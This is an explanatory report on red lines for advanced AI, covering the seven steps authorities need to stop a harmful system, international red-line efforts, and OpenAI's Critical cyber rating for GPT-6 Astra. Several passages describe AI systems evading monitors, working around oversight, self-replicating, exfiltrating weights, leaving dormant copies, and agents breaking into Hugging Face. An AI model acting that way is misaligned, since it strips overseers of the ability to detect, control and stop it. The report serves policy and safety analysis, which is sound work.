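# Red lines for advanced AI systems, and how authorities could still stop a system after it has done harm

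## What a red line is and what it takes to stop an AI system

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit, fixed in advance, that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross. The idea comes from arms control and humanitarian law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all treat certain risks as intolerable, to be prohibited rather than managed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to look for comparable thresholds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A later campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

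Much of the debate is about how capable an AI system may become before the police could no longer stop it. This has become urgent because developers now set models up as agents, which act by themselves, for example by running code or using websites. An agent can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, such as breaking into a computer. Police are used to human offenders, who are in one place at a time and can usually be identified, but software can run in several countries at once, on machines whose owners don't know it is there. In tests, some current systems have also worked around human oversight.

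### Four kinds of red line

What a red line limits determines what an inspector or a court would later have to measure. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors, separates limits on what people do with AI from limits on what AI systems do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance. A limit on use works like most law, in that investigators can establish who set up the cameras and why, and a court can then punish that person. But it is little help to them when a system does harm that nobody asked for.

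A behavioural red line covers that case. It bans something a system does, such as copying itself without permission, whatever the system is able to do and whoever gave it instructions. Russell and the co-authors want such a line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but they admit that several of their candidates fall short. Whether a system has "advised" on a weapon of mass destruction, for example, depends partly on what the person asking already knew. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that testers can look for self-replication because it involves identifiable actions, but that "power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a system that gathers extra computing power for a harmless task is, in some sense, seeking power too. Even when a ban is well defined, testers can observe a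 violation that happens, but no finite set of tests can show that one never will. The essay concludes that developers of today's language models probably could not prove compliance.

A capability threshold applies earlier. It is a stated level of ability that triggers restrictions or safeguards once a model reaches it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes this as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has ability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay the model. One of its examples is a threshold in Google's safety framework for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Testers can measure much of this ability before any harm occurs, for instance by having a model guide an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty. Passing a test under controlled conditions is still different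 from raising the risk in the world, so Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

Ability is also only part of what makes a system dangerous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses instead on deployment, meaning what a developer or customer intends to use a system for and the environment it runs in. For example, a model that is very good at breaking into computers can do little on a machine without a network connection, while a mediocre one may do a lot if it has a company's passwords.

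The remaining kind of line, a compute threshold, limits the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan, would base a licensing system for developers on such thresholds. They are attractive because anyone who knows the hardware can calculate the total before training starts. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) accordingly sees no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds, but expects capability thresholds to take significant further work. However, the total doesn't measure what a model has learned. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of calculation, so a fixed threshold becomes more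 permissive each year. It also has no effect on models that already exist.

### Weights, chips and copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Producing that file is called training, and for a frontier model it occupies thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. It takes far less computing power, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. A ban on training therefore doesn't stop a system that is already doing harm, because that requires stopping inference. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities that a government would have to build, along with a third for restricting post-training, the adjustments developers make to a model after its main training run.

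How hard it is to stop inference depends mostly on who has the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send requests over the internet. The host can disconnect one customer or, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* observes, shut down the data centre. Either step also stops an agent running elsewhere, such as on somebody's laptop, if it relies on the hosted model for every decision. Stopping a strong system is still more work than unplugging one machine because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, such systems run across many computers at the same time.

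Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot stop a user by closing an account. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button". The same is true of models whose weights are stolen or leaked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. If that holds, abilities that only a few companies host today will be available to download within about a year, with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily.

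Software still depends on physical things. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Each is a possible place to intervene, though cutting off electric power would also hurt people.

### Seven steps from the act to a confirmed stop

Computer security teams have a standard sequence for handling incidents, from detection through containment to recovery. Police and regulators must also identify who is responsible and have a legal basis for acting. Their task has the same seven steps for a petty fraud by a shopping agent as for an attack on a power grid.

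1. Notice the act. Somebody has to see that something happened and recognise it as harm. For now this falls mainly to developers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection rests on the companies' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that open models are harder to watch. Monitors also miss things. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried its automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, half of them escaped it in all ten trials and it caught only eight every time, Axios reported. An act that resembles ordinary traffic defeats this step, and so does a victim who never complains.

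2. Trace it to a system. Investigators must work out that an AI system was responsible, and which one. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four crisis exercises that the research organisation RAND ran with current and former US officials and outside analysts. A fictional cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China had done it, participants wanted to mobilise against China. If an uncontrolled AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once. They could not do both. Hijacked or rented machines, which hide where an attack began, are the usual obstacle here.

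3. Find who runs it. This means the person or company that set the system going and can be made to answer for it. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance-work platforms, the places where an AI system might acquire resources. False names and stolen accounts defeat such checks. In the worst case no operator exists any more, because the system keeps itself running.

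4. Have the legal power. Mondaq calls the grounds on which governments can order a shutdown "muddled and fragmented". California's government proposed in November 2026 that state officials should be able to halt a model at once in the face of an imminent catastrophe; as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports, the state has no such power today. A gap in the statute book can defeat an intervention as thoroughly as any technical trick, and so can a border. Somani and colleagues add that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

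5. Reach the machines. An order achieves nothing until someone with access carries it out. Participants in the RAND exercises rated the US government's own ability to shut down networked robots, vehicles and infrastructure as poor, Smith and colleagues write, and thought it would depend on the companies that build and run them, some of them foreign. An uncooperative owner or a foreign jurisdiction can block this step, and so can hardware that nobody has on a register.

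6. Stop every copy. In a data centre this is relatively straightforward. For a system that has spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure that it is technically feasible at all. Gruetzemacher warns of dormant copies that start up again once the emergency measures end. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, went through three last resorts against a system spread over the whole world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. None looked reliable. Covering even a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 detonations, with unknown effects on shielded equipment and a serious risk of nuclear war.

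7. Confirm the stop and keep the evidence. Officials have to satisfy themselves that nothing is still running, which is awkward because nobody can easily prove the deletion of a file. They also need the logs and a preserved copy of the system, both for a court and to learn what went wrong. The two aims conflict. Wiping a machine quickly may end the harm and destroy the record of it, and a developer that kept poor logs leaves little to recover in any case.

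A failure at one step usually undermines the steps after it. If each of the seven steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Delay is similarly damaging. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may not work if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

### Why prevention and enforcement belong together

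Most law lets people act and penalises them if they do harm. That approach has advantages for AI too, since rules made too early can block useful work. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. Banks would respond to the first cases by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and opportunities for fraud might shrink before losses became very large. Karnofsky would therefore reserve tripwires for threats that, despite such countermeasures, have a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage or a non-trivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion.

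Correcting an AI system after it has done harm works only if society can bear the first harm and someone can still stop the system. The first condition could fail if a model helped with a biological weapon, even if its host switched it off within a minute. The second might fail if a program spread by itself and stole small sums, even if each theft was trivial. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that fines and even criminal sentences cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, and therefore calls for developers to prove safety before release. One candidate for a red line is therefore the level of capability at which either condition fails.

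Nobody can observe that level directly. The only conclusive test would be to let a system loose and try to stop it. The moment of crossing may not be visible either. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people could lose their capacity to decide for themselves without any clear, dramatic event. Substitutes such as test scores have their own weakness. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw an inherent tradeoff, in which the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it follows the risk it was meant to capture.

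The level also depends on the defenders. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which people could regain control only at extreme cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all, and argues that better security, such as physical shutdown controls for power plants, can turn the second into the first. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* goes furthest, arguing that open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival if society could reliably stop even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, at the moment it tried to do harm. It is very doubtful that society could do this, and Vermeer, by contrast, concludes from the lack of reliable countermeasures that prevention matters most.

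Either way, a threshold needs to cover the authorities' ability to stop a system as well as the model itself. The same weights might be stoppable in a country with registered data centres and practised investigators, but not in one with neither. David Manheim argues in a comment on the forum LessWrong that red lines are worth having only if they can be enforced. The ability to enforce them can at least be estimated from how far and how fast authorities have got through the seven steps in past incidents.

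## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: an attempt at an international list

In March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere agreed on five red lines for AI systems. Under their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". None should unduly increase its own power and influence, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other four.

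The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a line. They also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign that calls for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with working enforcement. It began during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and is managed by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include employees of companies that the agreement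 would restrain, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security.

They have not agreed on the lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples but endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Six of the examples concern uses of AI, such as letting a system decide on a nuclear launch. The other four concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can switch off. Two of the Beijing lines, on power seeking and deception, have no counterpart among the ten. Leaving the list open probably made the call easier to sign, but the hardest work, choosing and defining the lines, still has to be done.

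### What governments have agreed by December 2026

Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement. The organisers had proposed steps towards it. Countries would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, the UN's new scientific panel on AI would explain which lines were clear and verifiable, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a defined set. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would allow treaty negotiations to begin.

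The Geneva dialogue brought all 193 member states together. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scientific panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. Both co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had signed the Global Call. The G7 leaders, meeting in France in June, made commitments on children's safety and otherwise talked mainly about supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

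On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", the closest thing to an official answer. They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when a system crosses a defined capability threshold. The statement is not binding and doesn't define any thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

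Diplomacy on military AI has a longer history but similar results. At a summit in Spain in February, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. China and the US did not sign, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. In November, countries at UN-backed talks in Geneva extended their work on a possible autonomous weapons accord by two years without committing to binding limits, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would move the target to late 2027.

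The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the leading models. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

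The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), writes that Trump said the two sides agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks includes this last point. "Always under human control" resembles a red line, but with no definition of control and nobody to check compliance, no one could show that either country had broken it.

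The organisers of the Global Call cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as evidence that smaller countries can create binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to join. The comparison is limited because a country that joins the Mine Ban Treaty gives up its own mines, whereas a country with no frontier developer has little to give up, and the developers would remain outside an AI treaty. Such countries do have customers, and the Beijing proposal to tie market access to an audit would use that leverage, although a company might leave a small market instead.

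### Unauthorised self-replication

Russell and colleagues' criteria for a behavioural red line (clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality) are a useful check on any candidate. In the World Economic Forum article, they add that compliance should take real engineering. If a developer could satisfy the line with a simple filter on the model's outputs, the line would do little for safety. A developer can demonstrate compliance before release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

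The three published versions of the self-replication red line differ on what counts as a breach, although the line seems to do well on clarity. IDAIS's Beijing line rules out the ability to copy, the World Economic Forum article rules out the act, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests banning the development and deployment of systems that have the ability. A model that could copy itself but never has is in breach of the Beijing line, and its developer would be in breach of the Global Call's, but under the World Economic Forum's version there is no breach yet. If an operator permits an agent to install itself on a second server and it does so without further help, it would breach the Beijing line, which seems to require both approval and assistance. Under the Global Call's version, the operator's approval would be enough to avoid a breach.

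Enforcing a ban on self-replication requires monitoring systems in use and catching one that copies itself, while enforcing a ban on the ability to self-replicate requires a test. The inspector could put the system in a sealed network, with an imitation cloud provider and payment service, and record how far it gets. It would have to obtain its own weights, secure a machine that can run them, start the copy there and keep it going without help. It makes sense to score these stages separately, because a developer can block them separately. The difficulty of obtaining the weights depends partly on their size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, which gives staff a fair chance to notice. On a data-centre connection a hundred times faster, it takes 80 seconds, so the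 developer needs automatic limits on outgoing traffic. An agent that only sends requests to a hosted model can copy only its own program, and the host can still cut those copies off from the model.

A system that completes all four stages has the ability. It's less clear what to conclude about a system that completes only three, and none of the versions sets a pass mark. A ban on development also has a timing problem, because the test only shows the developer that a system is forbidden after it has been built.

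Much copying is harmless, too. Cloud software starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, and an agent may launch several others to split up a task. Presumably neither should count, because a person approved the arrangement beforehand and can end it. A workable rule would probably require operators to record the machines, number of copies and duration they have approved, and would treat any copy outside those limits as a breach. The inspector could then compare the record with what is running.

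The other half of the Beijing line, on self-improvement, is much harder to test. It covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. Developers already use AI to help build their next models, so the inspector would have to judge how much of the work people still do. The definitions may be needed soon. The organisers of the Global Call cite expert forecasts, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, that give a median date of 2027 for AI that can replicate and spread across the internet by itself.

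### Systems that nobody can immediately terminate

The termination principle, another of the Global Call's examples, would ban the development of systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control. It comes from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which required shutting down any system once human control could no longer be ensured. The newer version governs how developers build a system, so an inspector can find a breach before anything has gone wrong.

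The obvious test is a drill in which the inspector orders a stop without warning and measures how long the last copy takes to stop. This requires a register of everywhere the weights are stored or running, including machines at cloud companies and large customers. The off switch should also work without the system's cooperation, for example by cutting power or network access, because the principle is meant for cases where ordinary control has failed. A developer would be in breach if the drill took too long or the inspector found an unregistered copy.

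"Immediately" needs to be defined as a time limit, and the right limit will vary by system. A minute could be too long for an agent that trades shares, but very hard to achieve for a model that runs in a dozen data centres. A sudden stop can also do harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the system. This red line is therefore less universal than the ban on self-replication, and perhaps less clear.

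Read literally, the principle would also stop developers from publishing the weights of any system that people might lose control of, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The organisers don't discuss this consequence. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes weights, signed the Global Call, but signing does not mean endorsing any particular line. The drafters of a treaty would have to decide whether to prohibit publishing the weights of such systems.

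Governments rarely ask for tests of whether people can stop or override an AI system. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found only four provisions on such testing. Three are in an assessment framework for government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, and the fourth is in India's AI guidelines.

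### What the Athens workshop recommended

The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, met in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed how to turn red lines into enforceable rules. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists ideas that had notable support there but not full consensus.

Some of the proposed red lines on loss of control would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial and cloud-computing services. For self-replication, this has a practical advantage over testing whether a model can copy itself, because an inspector can check a list of permissions, and a model without money or machines has few places to put a copy. The drawback is that many customers want agents specifically to use these services. Participants also discussed an outright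 ban on models that update their own weights in real time.

The participants recommended that regulators measure whether companies keep to the limits in their existing safety frameworks, and that cloud providers log and disclose very large computing jobs. They also recommended that certain capability milestones automatically trigger tighter restrictions, but did not define any. They expected every choice of milestone to be contentious because AI is already helping to improve AI. There was strong consensus that evaluators with no ties to industry should test models before release. Under one proposal, governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private certifiers to check models against it, much as product-safety laboratories check products. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate.

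Participants broadly agreed that building such rules into public procurement, financing and sector regulation was more realistic than waiting for an ambitious treaty. This plan is more modest than the Global Call's, although The Future Society helped to organise both efforts. It is also easier to carry out, but procurement rules bind only companies that want to sell to the government. Participants expected another gap in national security, where governments and developers would claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

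### Objections from AI researchers

Many people who work on AI are not persuaded that red lines would help. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems in implementing them. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research.

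The sample was not representative, because only 14% of those invited took part and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The questions were also mostly about AI that improves AI, so the answers may not apply to topics such as biological weapons.

One objection, described earlier, is that a concrete line tends to drift from the real risk. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) offers a partial reply. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants countries to agree on several warning signs, including rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself and unusual increases in computing power. Several indicators should be harder to game than one, though rivals could still argue about how many have to change before anyone must act. The IDAIS approach would make developers prove their case, so regulators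 wouldn't need to devise a perfect test, but they would still have to judge the proof.

Other interviewees worried about timing. One researcher at a frontier company thought that reaching a threshold chosen today might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case the ban would have blocked progress for nothing. Another pointed out that lines drawn too late are useless. Wagman would make the restriction conditional, so that developers would slow or pause specified work only once warning signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards against it. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

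The strength of this reply depends on the red line. Society gives up very little if a model can't install itself on strangers' computers. But automated AI research could speed up medicine and much else, so society could give up a lot by drawing that line too early. On this line, the interviewees seem to me to have the stronger argument.

The last objection concerns enforcement. One frontier-company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. The Athens proposals would likewise scrutinize cloud providers and developers, not the general public. Wagman accepts that perfect verification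 is impossible, and aims only to make cheating expensive enough, and likely enough to be detected, that complying is the rational choice.

These replies are fairly convincing as long as dangerous systems need large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. They are much less convincing for open-weight models on private machines, because looking for a forbidden copy would mean searching people's computers. The surveillance objection will therefore become stronger if dangerous abilities reach models that anyone can download.

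### National laws mostly wait for harm

A treaty would be easier to write if countries already had similar bans at home. Schwab and colleagues looked for such bans in the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, up to the end of July 2026. One of the five authors works at The Future Society, so the survey is not independent of the campaign, but its findings are discouraging for the campaign's prospects.

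The survey found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber abilities. The survey excluded defence and national security law, so it may have missed some relevant rules.

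Even where governments address the same danger, such as loss of control, their approaches differ. Under ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates, AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches, while India calls for human approval of critical actions. These texts share no threshold or trigger, so negotiators could not simply copy a common rule from them.

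The list's emphasis on uses delays enforcement. Inspectors can test for a capability before a model is released, but authorities can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has attempted it, and on an outcome only after the harm has happened. That is tolerable for most offences, but a system that doubled its copies every day would grow from one copy to 128 in a week and more than 16,000 in two, so a delay of a few days could leave nobody able to stop it.

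Someone also has to notice a breach, but 56% of the prohibitions name no way to detect one. Most of the rest either rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or don't specify a monitor. By the survey's percentages, only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, lack a detection mechanism more often than average (27 of 39). Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts require, not what officials do in practice, so some authorities may monitor more closely than these figures suggest. But none of the prohibitions contains a capability threshold for them to enforce. For now, the most detailed capability thresholds are those that AI companies have written for themselves.

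## OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold: a company line that was crossed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published capability thresholds for its models since December 2023. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for cyberattacks. It had never given a model that rating. It began releasing Astra two days later.

### How OpenAI defined the threshold

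OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ability qualifies only if the harm would be new, compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to put right, so that authorities couldn't rely on stepping in afterwards.

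Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

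For a High model, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release and must protect the weights during development. A Critical model needs further safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because a thief or the model itself could cause damage before any customer uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. It committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had, and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

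OpenAI has set no threshold for self-replication, which the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out. It treats a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown as a subject for research, and may add a threshold later.

### Who measures it and who decides

Before release, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. A score above a level OpenAI chose in advance suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. Testers give the model the best available tools and use a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model.

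The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model, but they have no vote on the rating.

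Astra shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on scores alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, so the benchmark could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. OpenAI also worried that the training data had included the answers, and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert assessments, Astra then found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI has not published a number for how many critical systems count as "many", so whether these examples are enough is a matter of judgement.

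Outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

### The UK institute's simulated company network

Stronger outside evidence came three months after the release. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI had not planted an attack route for the models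 to find. It gave each model a machine connected to the network, no login details and the single objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour of work, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it was faster. Its twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly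 matters to an attacker who can pay $168 to try again.

The pace of improvement surprised the testers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No publicly released model had finished the test before April 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

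Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. It was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. But AISI didn't try to maximise the models' performance. Better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

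Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

The models received only a general goal, the network was hardened, and they devised new techniques, which AISI had not observed in its earlier tests. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*, this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The result fits OpenAI's definition least well on "from start to finish", because the configuration error meant the models did not have to break into the network themselves. AISI plans to test that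 separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it. Together with the flaws that Astra found in real software, the result makes the rating credible, although Zero Energy alone would not have established it.

### What the rating triggered

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Before it was sure, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, added protection for the model's weights, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

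OpenAI had already suspended some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't tell how much of the slowdown the threshold alone caused. On 18 August the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

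It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework requires. OpenAI could argue that a halt applies only until adequate safeguards exist, and that it had put new requirements in place before restarting. *Path to Astra* says that safeguards at this level must prevent criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. But it doesn't set out a general Critical standard comparable to the list of security controls that the framework requires for High models. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the update to the framework as future work, although it was already developing a model it suspected was Critical. An inspector would therefore have had little basis for judging whether OpenAI had met the condition for resuming.

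Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI adds separate filters and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

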